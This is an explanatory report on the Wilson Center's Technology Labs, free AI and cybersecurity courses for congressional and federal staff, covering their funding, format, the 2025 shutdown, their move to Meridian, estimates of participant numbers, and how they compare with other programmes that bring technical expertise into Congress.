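# The Wilson Center Technology Labs: who took part, and what they did for Congress's knowledge of AI

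## What were the Technology Labs, and what became of them?

The Wilson Center Technology Labs were free courses on artificial intelligence (AI), cybersecurity and digital assets such as cryptocurrency for US government staff. A typical Lab met for two hours a week over six weeks and took mid-level and senior staff from Congress or, later, federal agencies. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars (the Wilson Center), a Washington think tank, started the Labs in 2016 and by early 2025 counted more than 1,200 participants. In April 2025 the Center stopped running programmes to comply with an executive order. Another Washington organisation, Meridian International Center, took up the Labs that autumn and was still offering them in late 2026.

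Congress chartered the Wilson Center in 1968 as a memorial to President Woodrow Wilson. The charter's purpose was to strengthen the "fruitful relation between the world of learning and the world of ..." (quoted in Wilson Center, 2022). Congress supplied about 30% of the budget, and private donations and grants made up the rest, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*.

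One way to pursue that purpose was to teach congressional staff, because members of Congress vote on far more subjects than they can study. Personal office staff brief a single member on bills and advise that member on votes. Committee staff draft a committee's bills and prepare its hearings. Either kind of aide may have to handle AI with no technical training and little guidance. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes aides who come to him with little more than "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI".

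Congress once had more technical help of its own. From the early 1970s, the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency in the legislative branch, wrote studies of new technologies for committees. Congress withdrew its funding in 1995 and the office closed. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, cited in a Brennan Center for Justice report, 81% called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, and 24% were very satisfied with their access. The question covered policy expertise in general, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much staff wanted teaching on technology.

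### Origins and money

The Wilson Center created the Labs without a commission from Congress. Jane Harman, a former California congresswoman who then ran the Center, proposed the first one after a similar foreign-policy course had attracted interest on Capitol Hill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber* (2016). The Congressional Cybersecurity Lab began its first series in January 2016 and had a waiting list for later series by the end of that month. Meg King, a former House aide who had worked on cybersecurity legislation, ran it, and the Wilson Center's *Meg King* lists her as founder of the Tech Labs. King told Nextgov/FCW that technology scared people who did not know how it worked, and that the course was meant to remove that fear.

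The Hewlett Foundation, a California philanthropy, funded the Labs. Its grant record, *Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars* (2015), shows $400,000 over two years, awarded in November 2015 to create the Cybersecurity Lab. The foundation added $45,000 in August 2017 to cover three months, and another $305,000 in February 2018 to cover two years. The grants totaled $750,000, enough to carry the course into early 2020. Hewlett had also funded a pilot of the Center's foreign-policy school, with two sessions of six to eight weeks for 20 to 25 staff. The Labs ended up with a similar format, lasting six weeks and admitting no more than 25 people at a time.

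The AI Lab came later, and its starting date is uncertain. The Wilson Center (2020) announced its sixth series on AI in June 2020. If it ran two or three series a year, the first would have started between late 2017 and late 2018, but this is only an estimate from the numbering. The Center's statements that it had trained staff "since 2016" refer to the Labs as a whole, and the Cybersecurity Lab dates from that year.

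The source of the AI Lab's funding is also unclear. Hewlett's three grants name only the Cybersecurity Lab. The Center may have found another donor for the AI Lab, or it may have paid for it from its general budget, which combined federal and private money.

The AI Lab began as a course for Congress. In December 2020 the Wilson Center's *A Critical Non-Partisan Policy Concern* described the Labs as seminars for congressional staff, with executive-branch staff to join "soon". By 2024 the Center was running separate AI series for the two branches. It then added an Advanced AI Lab for people who had already taken the introductory one. The Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* lists the first advanced series for congressional staff from 28 June to 23 August 2024, and one for the executive branch starting 6 September. The Center also ran a shorter Digital Assets Lab, with five sessions.

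### How a Lab worked

An AI Lab met on Fridays from 2 to 4 pm for six weeks, a total of twelve hours. It was free, but applicants had to compete for a place. The Center moved the classes online during the pandemic and had brought most of them back to its building by mid-2024. In that summer's advanced series, four of the six sessions were in person and two were on Zoom.

The teachers were mostly outsiders, drawn from companies, universities, government and non-profits. The Wilson Center advertised for one to lead the session on national security, AI and innovation, with at least seven years' experience in technology policy and a graduate degree or its equivalent. The person would develop a two-hour presentation with the Center's staff, deliver it three times, revise it in response to feedback and keep up a reading list. Candidates had to state the pay they wanted. This was a more settled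 arrangement than a series of guest lectures, because the Center was buying a repeatable class and keeping some control over its content.

Each course included practical exercises. Participants in the AI Lab did theirs on computers, according to the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* as of late 2024. According to the Center's *Congressional Cybersecurity Lab*, participants in that course did tabletop exercises, splitting into groups each week to role-play a scenario that emphasized Congress's role.

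After each class, participants could discuss the week's material and get to know one another at a networking session, which the Center treated as a main part of the programme. Anyone who attended at least five of the six sessions became an alumnus and was invited to private briefings, study trips and "Masterclasses", which were single seminars on narrower subjects. The Wilson Center's *AI, Semiconductors, and the Importance of Technology Education for Policymakers* describes two of these, one on the use of AI in making chips and one on the chips that run AI. Both were private. Policy staff questioned the experts, and people from industry heard what was worrying policymakers. The Labs were also off the record, which probably helps to explain why nearly every description of them comes from the Center.

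The table compares the late 2024 and summer 2025 versions of the introductory AI Lab with the Advanced AI Lab of spring 2025. The 2025 topics come from the schedule the Wilson Center published early that year.

| Session | AI Lab, late 2024 | AI Lab, planned for summer 2025 | Advanced AI Lab, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI 101 | AI 101 | AI development and the frontier |
| 2 | Bias, transparency and fairness in AI systems | Hands-on machine learning and use cases | AI safety and security |
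| 3 | Hands-on workshop in data science and machine learning | Computational governance | AI and open source |
| 4 | National security, AI and innovation | National security, AI and innovation | AI and science |
| 5 | China and AI | China and AI | AI and cybersecurity |
| 6 | AI 102: applications and use cases | AI 102: emerging research and applications | Deepfakes: risks and responses |

The introductory course spent about half its time on how the technology works and what people use it for. Two of the remaining sessions covered national security and China, and the Center asked applicants to "aspire to a career shaping national security policy", so the course was not designed for aides who handled areas such as health or labour policy. By 2025, the course no longer had a session on bias and fairness but had added one on computational governance, which may have included some of the old material.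 Only the Advanced Lab had a separate session on AI safety, so staff who took just the first course could have missed the subject or met it only in passing.

### The shutdown of 2025

The Labs began 2025 normally. On 24 January, Kellee Wicker, who directed the Center's Science and Technology Innovation Program, including the Labs, posted on social media that the year's first cohort was going through the Advanced AI Lab (Wicker 2025). A second advanced series was due to start on 21 March.

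On 14 March President Trump issued an executive order that reduced the Center to its minimum statutory functions. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, arrived in the week of 31 March. *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank* (Bravender, 2025) reports that the Center's Republican leader then stepped down, that fellows received termination notices and that a discussion of wildlife trafficking planned for Thursday 3 April never took place. News broke that day that about 130 employees were on leave and shut out of their email. Daily Sabah, relaying a New York Times report, wrote that they would be paid for the time being and dismissed soon afterwards. Five positions remained because the charter required them: a president, two federal employees and two researchers on fellowships.

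On 7 April the Wilson Center (2025) emailed its members and friends to say that it was "no longer continuing with planned Wilson Center programming and activities". It would keep a few fellowships to meet its legal mandate. The Center did not mention the Labs in the email, so what happened to each series has to be inferred from the calendar.

The spring Advanced AI Lab was scheduled to meet on 21 and 28 March, 4, 11 and 25 April, and 2 May. The first two classes were due before DOGE arrived and could have gone ahead. The third was due the day after the news that the staff were on leave, and the last three were due after the email. If the Center stopped when the evidence suggests it did, the cohort had at most two of its six classes, or four hours of teaching.

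Applications for the summer congressional AI Lab had opened on 31 March, the week DOGE arrived. Classes were to run from 16 May to 11 July, with an executive-branch series to follow from 25 July. Neither is likely to have taken place at the Center, which by then had given up its planned programming and lost nearly all its staff. This too is an inference, because the Center never updated its Labs page, which in November 2026 still carried the 2025 schedule and invited congressional staff to apply by 2 May.

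### After the shutdown

The Center survived in a much smaller form. *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze* (Bravender, 2025) quotes the Center's new president, Natasha Jacome, describing the months after the order as "a transition period". By November 2026, the Wilson Center's *Staff Team* listed nine staff and a consultant, none with "technology" in their title.

When the Center resumed teaching congressional staff, it chose foreign policy as the subject. Bravender (2026), in *DOGE-targeted think tank restarts fellowships*, reported that the Center announced the return of its Congressional Fellowship Program in February 2026. The Wilson Center (2026) reported 29 fellows in the spring cohort and scheduled a second round for 18 September to 30 October. The program keeps the familiar format of six sessions, with a certificate and entry to an alumni network for those who attend five. The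 Center has not revived the Labs, which grew from this kind of course.

Meridian International Center, a nonpartisan diplomacy organisation founded in 1960, now runs the Labs. *Meridian Expands Senior Leadership to Drive Strategic Growth and Global Engagement* announced that Wicker had joined from the Wilson Center as vice president for technology, innovation and space. On 14 October 2025 Meridian held a reception, in partnership with SeedAI, to welcome the Tech Labs to its programmes. Meridian's account of the evening does not mention the Wilson Center, and the terms of any transfer are not public. Even so, this is clearly a continuation of the same programme, since Meridian dates the Labs to 2016, uses the same six-week format and five-session rule, and counts the earlier alumni in its total of 1,500.

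The Labs' funding may have changed more than their teaching. Meridian International Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services as donors of between $100,000 and $249,999 each, and Meta as a donor in the band below. It also lists the investment firm General Catalyst, whose institute's president, Teresa Carlson, sits on Meridian's board and helped to launch the Labs there. These companies support Meridian as a whole, so the list does not show who pays for the Labs. But a course on AI policy now has a host with several large AI companies among its donors, and any future account of the Labs' independence would need to establish whether the companies' money helps pay for the course.

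Meridian International Center's 2026 calendar had three AI courses. An introductory Lab met on six Monday mornings between 22 June and 3 August, with sessions on AI foundations, national security, Chinese AI, computing infrastructure and new research. The Advanced AI Lab met on six Fridays between 25 September and 6 November. Meridian opened it to any current US government employee with earlier training in AI, whereas the Wilson Center had admitted only its own alumni. Meridian also added the economic effects of AI to the subjects. The third course was a two-day pilot for diplomats.

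Legislative staff remain eligible, according to Meridian International Center's *The Meridian Tech Labs*. But in 2026 none of Meridian's three courses was for Congress alone, and congressional staff were competing for places with the rest of the federal government. The Wilson Center had begun with a Lab for congressional staff and kept a separate AI series for them until the end.

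## Who took part, and how many were they?

The Wilson Center's total of more than 1,200 participants includes agency staff as well as congressional staff, and people who took Labs on subjects other than AI. It may also count some people twice. The number of congressional staff who took an AI Lab must be well below 1,200, but it can't be calculated from the Center's published figures.

### Who could apply

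The Center invited "mid- to senior-level" staff to the Labs without defining the phrase. It recruited for its foreign-policy course in the same terms, and the Wilson Center's *Foreign Policy Fellowship Program Application* (2021) defines them broadly, as committee staff, communications staff, and legislative staff from legislative correspondent upwards. Legislative correspondents, who mostly answer constituents' letters about policy, hold one of the more junior jobs in a member's office. The Labs also took "exceptional rising leaders" who had not reached the middle ranks, so a participant could be anyone from a committee's senior adviser to an aide a year or two out of university.

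People on temporary postings could apply too. In its *Artificial Intelligence Lab FAQ*, which seems to date from before the AI Lab had separate series for each branch, the Wilson Center promised "strong preference" to people working on Capitol Hill, including fellows placed in congressional offices by outside programmes and agency employees on loan to Congress. Once executive-branch staff had their own AI series, the Wilson Center kept this preference for the Cybersecurity Lab. Fellows and borrowed staff usually leave within a year or so, so Congress soon lost some of the people who had taken part.

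Applicants did not have to work on technology. At first the Wilson Center welcomed staff who hoped to work on it but had little experience. By 2025 it was inviting "all staff, even if technology is not your current focus". There is a good case for this, because aides change subjects often, and those who cover health or banking will encounter AI in that work. But it also means that some participants may never have advised a member on AI.

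Each series had 25 places. Applicants answered written questions and could add a letter of recommendation from their member of Congress, or from a chief of staff if the member was too busy. Anyone the Center turned down could apply again, as could anyone who won a place but could not attend enough classes. The Center did not give the number of applicants, so it is hard to tell how selective the Labs were.

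The Advanced AI Lab had tighter rules. The Wilson Center limited it to alumni, gave priority to those who could attend all six classes, and warned that it would probably not take several people from the same office. This helped spread the places across more offices, but even 25 aides from 25 different members' offices would work for fewer than 5% of the 535 senators and representatives.

### The executive-branch series

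The Wilson Center probably held its first AI Lab for executive-branch staff in 2021 or 2022, since it had not yet admitted them in December 2020. Its *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), which it sent to Congress that March, mentions "Congressional or Executive branch training programs" as part of its work. The earliest series with known dates, which the Center did not describe as its first, met online on six Fridays between 16 September and 28 October 2022, according to an emailed invitation, *Executive Branch AI Lab* (2022).

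By 2024 the agencies had a large share of the AI places. The Wilson Center had planned that summer's Advanced AI Lab for congressional staff alone. It then delayed the start by two weeks, extended the application deadline from 14 June to 1 July, and announced on its revised page that the series would be a joint one for both branches. It gave no reason. Perhaps too few congressional alumni had applied, or the Center wanted the two groups to meet.

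The table lists the AI series that the Center scheduled from that summer until it stopped its programmes in April 2025.

| Dates | Level | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July to 6 September 2024 | Advanced | Alumni from both branches |
| 6 September to 18 October 2024 | Advanced | Executive-branch alumni |
| 25 October to 13 December 2024 | Introductory | Executive-branch staff |
| From January 2025 | Advanced | Alumni |
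| 21 March to 2 May 2025 (cut short) | Advanced | Alumni |

None of these was an introductory course for Congress, and the one planned for May 2025 almost certainly never met. Unless the Center added a series missing from its published schedules, no congressional aide started the introductory AI Lab in the programme's last nine months at the Center. Interest in AI was intense during this period, but the Center spent most of it teaching former participants.

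There is little evidence of which agencies sent staff. Meridian International Center invited alumni and supporters to its reception for the Labs in October 2025, and its photo captions name six federal employees, from the National Archives, the Small Business Administration, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the FBI. Meridian did not say which of them were alumni, and people photographed at a reception are a poor sample of participants. The captions do at least suggest that interest went beyond the security agencies, even though the Center had asked for applicants who wanted a career in national security.

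### The published totals

The Wilson Center gave three running totals of Labs participants. Its *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2024* (March 2023) refers to "our 800+ Labs alumni". A year later, its *Budget Justification for the Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) gives "1000+ Labs alumni". The Labs page online in spring 2025 said that "more than 1,200 government staffers from Capitol Hill and federal agencies" had taken part since 2016. The same paragraph mentions the Center's "56 year" legacy, which dates it to about 2024 if counted from the 1968 charter, so the total may have been some months old by spring 2025. The March 2022 justification describes the Labs but gives no total.

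The Wilson Center's annual reports give larger numbers, but these also include graduates of the foreign-policy course. The Center reported 1,889 graduates of the two programmes together for 2022 and "more than" 1,800 for 2023. The 2023 figure should have been clearly higher, because the foreign-policy course took about 100 people a year and the Labs total was rising too. The Center seems to have rounded the old number without updating it, which is a reason to treat its other round numbers with some caution.

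Those reports also contain the only breakdown by party. Democrats made up 52% of graduates in the first and 53% in the second, Republicans 43% and then 42%, and independents 5% in both. This suggests that the Center's training as a whole attracted both parties in fairly even numbers. The split within the Labs could have been different, because the foreign-policy course may have supplied more than half of the graduates. The Center also did not explain how it classified agency staff, who don't work for a party's office. Some of them may be counted among the independents, whom the Center labelled "Independent/Nonpartisan" in the 2023 report.

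None of these documents breaks down the Labs' own participants by chamber, party, type of office or branch of government, and none gives the size of any cohort.

### Do the totals add up?

At 25 people a series, 1,200 participants would fill 48 series. The Labs ran at the Center for a little over nine years, so there would have been about five series a year, which is plausible for a programme that covered several subjects.

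The growth after 2023 is harder to explain. If the Center rounded each total down to the nearest hundred, "800+" meant fewer than 900, and the count rose by at least 300 between March 2023 and spring 2025, enough to fill twelve series. But the AI series in the table had room for only about 25 newcomers, all from the executive branch. The other 275 would have had to come from eleven full series in the sixteen months before July 2024, or from Labs on cybersecurity and digital assets.

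That is possible, but there are other explanations. One is that the Center changed whom it was counting. The 2023 and 2024 totals cover alumni, who had met the attendance rule, while the 2025 total covers everyone who had "participated", which could include people who dropped out. If a fifth of each cohort failed to finish, for instance, 1,000 alumni would already have meant 1,250 participants, and the change in definition could explain the whole of the last increase.

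The Center may also have counted people once for each Lab they took. The four advanced series in the table had up to 100 places, all for alumni. Some staff probably also took courses in two subjects. The Center expected this, since it told AI Lab applicants they could reuse a recommendation letter from an earlier Cybersecurity Lab application. If the figure of 1,200 counts places filled, the number of different people is lower, perhaps by a hundred or more.

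The cohorts may also have had more than 25 people. The Center wrote that it "planned" to accept no more than 25, and holding classes online during the pandemic would have made it easy to admit more. Without attendance records, there is no way to tell which of these explanations are right, and several could be true at once.

The same problem affects Meridian International Center's total of 1,500 alumni, which probably counts more kinds of participant than the Wilson Center's "more than 1,200" and is not good evidence of growth since the move. Meridian was already using the figure when it advertised its summer 2026 course. Even if the Wilson Center's figure meant 1,299, another 200 people would have had to graduate in little more than a year. That is eight full series, in a period when the Labs lost their host institution and Meridian's first scheduled AI series had not yet begun.

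### How many were congressional staff trained in AI?

The figure of 1,200 participants does not show how many congressional staff studied AI, because the Center did not publish what share of places were in AI Labs, what share of those places went to congressional staff, or how many people came more than once.

By the summer of 2020, the Center had announced six AI series. At 25 people each, these trained at most 150 people, so most of the AI Lab's participants must have come later, when executive-branch staff were taking some of the places.

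Anything beyond that is a guess, and reasonable guesses vary widely. If 40% of all places were in AI Labs and half of those went to congressional staff, the Labs trained 240 congressional staff in AI. If the shares were 70% and 85%, they trained about 710. Repeat attendance would lower both numbers. A few hundred is a fair description, but the claim that the Labs trained 1,200 congressional staff in AI overstates the figure, possibly several times over.

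### How much of Congress did the Labs reach?

Members' offices and committees employ roughly 10,000 to 15,000 people. If all 1,200 participants had been different congressional aides, and all had stayed in Congress, they would have made up 8% to 12% of that workforce. A few hundred would have made up about 2% to 5%. The share would be higher among aides who work on legislation, because many congressional employees answer phones, manage schedules or help constituents from offices in the member's home state.

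Not all of the aides who took part stayed in Congress. Aides often leave after a short time because the hours are long and other jobs pay better, and those who work for a member who retires or loses an election have to find new work. Five congressional elections took place between the first Lab in January 2016 and the shutdown. The Center's totals include people who have since left, so an aide who took the Cybersecurity Lab in 2016 and left for a law firm in 2018 would still be among the 1,200 counted in 2025.

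If the Labs had trained 1,200 congressional aides in equal numbers each year for nine years, and a quarter of those still in Congress had left each year, about 490, or two in five, would remain at the end. If only 15% had left each year, about 680 would remain. These departure rates are illustrative assumptions, and the true rate would depend on who attended. Senior committee staff may stay for a decade, while a fellow may leave before the next Lab begins. The AI Lab also started later than the Cybersecurity Lab, so its alumni had less time to leave.

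Aides who leave an office do not always leave Congress. An aide who moves from a House member's office to a Senate committee keeps the training and may have more use for it there. Others go to federal agencies, where they may apply AI law instead of helping to write it. The Center could have tracked these moves through its alumni network, but it never published how many alumni still worked in Congress. Because the programme was meant to help Congress understand technology, that number would have been more useful than the cumulative total.

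## How did the Labs compare with other ways of bringing technical knowledge into Congress?

The Labs taught people who already worked for Congress. Outside organisations also place technologists in congressional offices as fellows, usually for about a year, and Congress employs specialists in its own research and audit agencies. A course can help an aide ask a lobbyist better questions, but it doesn't give the aide more time to work on AI. A fellow gives one office more staff time for AI, but usually leaves when the placement ends. An agency can keep experts for decades and serve every member, but its staff must stay neutral, so they can explain a bill to a senator but can't recommend how to vote.

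Time matters because few people in Congress work only on AI. In October 2026 no House member appeared to employ a personal aide dedicated to AI, according to Irwin's *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting the first. He told Irwin that in every other office AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle".

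### Teaching existing staff

The best-documented alternative to the Labs is the boot camp that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) has held for congressional staff each year since 2022. Stanford had run other boot camps for Congress since 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The institute flies staff from Washington to California for three days and pays for their lodging and meals. The boot camp accepts applications only from permanent mid-level and senior staff, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026), so it excludes the visiting fellows whom the Wilson Center welcomed.

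The boot camp offers more teaching than a Lab did. The August 2026 agenda in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has fifteen and a half hours of classes, plus laboratory visits and evening talks, compared with twelve hours in a Lab. It includes classes on health care, education and energy, which had no sessions of their own in the Labs' introductory course. An advantage of the Labs' weekly schedule was that an aide could take an idea back to the office and return with questions the following Friday.

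Stanford's attendance is also easier to check, because congressional staff have to disclose sponsored travel. The Labs met in Washington, so their participants had no travel to disclose. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) used the Stanford disclosures to count 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties. The 2026 booklet has biographies of 24 staff, of whom 11 worked for Democrats, ten for Republicans and three for committees with no party given.

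Other universities taught larger groups for less time. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reported that Johns Hopkins University experts were meeting about 50 congressional staff in Washington on a Friday that July to discuss AI in government, national security and ethics. Princeton had held similar sessions for congressional and federal agency staff in May and June.

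The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, launched a more convenient programme, AI 101, in 2024. It offers workshops on demand and online materials about the history of AI and its basic terms. The think tank developed the curriculum with advice from universities including Carnegie Mellon, and named Google as lead financial sponsor. The programme suits an aide who needs to learn quickly what machine learning is, but it's closer to the first session of a Lab than to the whole course.

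The Atlantic Council, a think tank focused mainly on international affairs, began a Congressional Cyber and Digital Policy Program in March 2024. The first group met over three months and ranged from research assistants to legislative directors, according to the Atlantic Council's *2024 cohort*. It also included placement fellows, so some of the experts whom other programmes had sent to Congress were also taking the course.

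The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, came closest to the Labs' format. Its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* advertised six weekly two-hour sessions in June and July 2026, off the record and with time for networking. But R Street offered to explore AI policy "through a market-oriented lens" and to teach its own research, whereas the Labs had relied mostly on outside teachers. Transformer reported that the Foundation for American Innovation also runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. Aides can learn a good deal from a course with a declared viewpoint, but they will probably need to hear the opposing case elsewhere.

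Georgetown University's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* met on Fridays, as the Labs once did. Its sessions ran from 4:30 to 7 pm between 20 March and 1 May 2026. It aimed to help staff write laws that agencies can carry out, so technology was only part of the subject.

### Placing technologists in offices

TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed technologists in Congress since 2015. Its founder, Travis Moore, had been an aide to a Democratic congressman for six years and found himself "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up", he told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). He copied the idea from a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Congress for a year.

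Applicants to TechCongress submit two essays, a policy memo and a résumé with their name removed. TechCongress reads these without knowing who wrote them, then holds interviews of 20 and 45 minutes and checks references. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes an early-career group of fellows with two to six years of experience and a senior group with at least eight. In 2027 the early-career fellows will serve from January to October and the senior fellows until December, with short extensions available.

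Early-career fellows get $6,500 a month, equivalent to $78,000 a year, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* puts the senior stipend at $96,750. TechCongress pays the stipends, so the host office gets a technologist without using its own salary budget.

TechCongress recruits people who know technology and spends three weeks teaching them how Congress works, whereas the Wilson Center's Labs taught technology to people who already knew Congress. In January 2026, new fellows practised writing memos and learned how to plan a hearing, according to TechCongress (2026). They then interviewed with offices and chose where to work.

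TechCongress (2025) announced that it hoped to recruit 20 fellows for 2026, up from 14 the year before. Sixteen arrived, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists placements for 15. Eight went to Democratic offices or committee staffs, six went to Republican ones, and one joined the House Appropriations Committee, with no party stated. That is close to the equal split between parties that TechCongress promises. Nine of the 15 had AI in their job descriptions, and others worked on subjects such as privacy, energy and chip exports.

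*11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026) reports that TechCongress had placed nearly 140 people by June 2026, and that 35 former fellows, or about a quarter, went on to full-time jobs in Congress. TechCongress estimates that a third of all its alumni stay in government, a third join think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in policy jobs. The programme was meant to bring technical knowledge into Congress, but it also provides companies with people who understand Congress.

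The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, pays people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work for one or two years in Congress, elsewhere in government or at think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Horizon pays its senior fellows roughly double what TechCongress pays its own, which should help it compete with technology companies for experienced people.

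### Employing experts inside Congress

Congress's own agencies don't rely on outside donors, and staff in both parties trust them. The Brennan Center for Justice cites research finding that even the most ideological congressional staff trusted these agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their views. The agencies also keep what they learn when a member loses an election.

But Congress has not kept them at full strength. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions and writes background reports, lost more than 27% of its employees between 1994 and 2015. It also stopped lending committees its experts, who had served much like placement fellows from inside the legislative branch.

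In June 2026 the CRS director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that the agency wanted $1.6 million to hire five people with data science and AI skills. They would mainly help CRS use AI in its own work rather than advise on AI policy. At the same hearing Donfried said that in tests only 3% of AI-written bill summaries had met CRS standards. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* pointed out that the agency had run those tests in fiscal 2024 on free versions of popular products. By 2026 the results were weak evidence about current models, and an agency with more AI specialists would probably have repeated the tests.

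The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, has done more than the Labs to replace the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. The GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. The team produced 46 technology assessments and short explainers between 2019 and 2022. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the closed office.

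The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year when it closed. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent would now cost close to $100 million a year. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), Max Moran wants Congress to rebuild the office so that members have a source of information besides the industry. Kosar says Congress hasn't done so because voters think it already has too many staff, and few politicians want to argue with them.

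The table sets these programmes beside the Labs. A dash marks something unknown.

| Programme | Length | People | Cost to staff or host office | Funder or host | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Labs | 12 hours over six weeks | Up to 25 a series | Free at the Wilson Center | Hewlett Foundation for cybersecurity; AI funder unclear | Meridian ran AI courses in 2026 |
| Stanford HAI boot camp | Three days | 27 in 2024; 24 in 2026 | Free, including travel | Stanford HAI | August 2026 |
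| Johns Hopkins session | One day | About 50 | — | Johns Hopkins | July 2024 |
| Princeton sessions | — | — | — | Princeton | June 2024 |
| Bipartisan Policy Center AI 101 | Workshops on demand | — | — | Google, lead sponsor | Launched in 2024 |
| Atlantic Council programme | Three months in 2024 | — | — | Atlantic Council | Autumn 2025 |
| R Street fellowship | 12 hours over six weeks | — | No fee listed | R Street | July 2026 |
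| Georgetown fellowship | Fridays for six weeks | — | — | Georgetown | May 2026; recruiting for 2027 |
| TechCongress | 10 to 13 months | 14 in 2025; 15 placed in 2026 | None; fellow receives a stipend | TechCongress | Fellows serving in 2026 |
| Horizon | One to two years | — | None; fellow receives a salary | Private donors | Recruiting in 2026 for 2027 |
| CRS | Permanent | Five AI and data staff requested | None | Congress | Operating in 2026 |
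| GAO technology team | Permanent | 157 in 2023; more than 100 in 2026 | None | Congress | Operating in 2026 |

### What do the hours show?

A Lab taught 25 people for twelve hours each, or 300 person-hours in total. A full-time fellow works about 2,000 hours a year, as many as six or seven Lab cohorts spent in class. If all 1,200 Lab participants had attended every class of a six-week course, together they would have received 14,400 hours of teaching over nine years. TechCongress's 15 fellows work that many hours in about six months.

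This measures how much time Congress spent in contact with technical knowledge. It doesn't measure whether a member voted differently or an aide caught a mistake in a bill. A fellow may spend months on an issue that the member then drops, and an aide may use one fact from a two-hour class in the week a committee rewrites its bill.

A fellow spends most of the 2,000 hours working, while a Lab's 300 hours prepare aides for work they may do later. If each of the 25 aides then spent two hours a week on AI, together they would do 2,500 hours of better-informed work in a year, more than the fellow. If most of them never handled AI again, they would do almost none.

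Teaching is also cheaper per person. The $750,000 that Hewlett gave the Cybersecurity Lab would pay about eleven early-career TechCongress fellows for ten months, before allowances and overheads. A course is probably better value for an office that already has a capable aide with some time for AI, but an office where nobody has the time needs another person.

Some offices use more than one of these programmes. Senators Mike Rounds and Brian Schatz, the House Appropriations Committee and the House select committee on China each had a TechCongress fellow in 2026 and sent an aide to Stanford that summer. The aide from Rounds's office, Joel Burke, was a former TechCongress fellow. The offices most interested in technology tend to be the ones that apply, so adding up the programmes' numbers overstates how much of Congress they reach.

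### The dispute over outside money

Critics object that companies with a stake in AI law help pay to educate Congress about AI. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund the salaries of AI fellows in Congress through a science nonprofit, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). According to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, AAAS replied that the five companies supplied about 35% of the programme's operating money and that foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. That makes the companies minority funders, but AAAS would still have had trouble replacing their share.

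The complaint about Horizon concerns its first funder, Open Philanthropy, which was also an early backer of OpenAI, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.* noted. A critic in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Others feared that Horizon's fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks from AI and away from rules on present harms.

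Horizon answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. By then it had placed nine fellows with Republican offices and six with Democratic ones, which is some evidence against a partisan motive. That balance doesn't settle the worry about priorities, since a funder can influence what Congress hears about by choosing which kinds of expert to pay for. Horizon's money has also become harder to trace. The two largest grants it received for 2024, as listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, were $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, which both pass on gifts from donors they don't have to name.

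TechCongress has drawn milder criticism. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation* emphasises that Travis Moore's earlier training work was mostly for Democratic staff, but the 2026 placements offer little evidence of partisan favouritism. TechCongress also requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, and they must follow House and Senate ethics rules.

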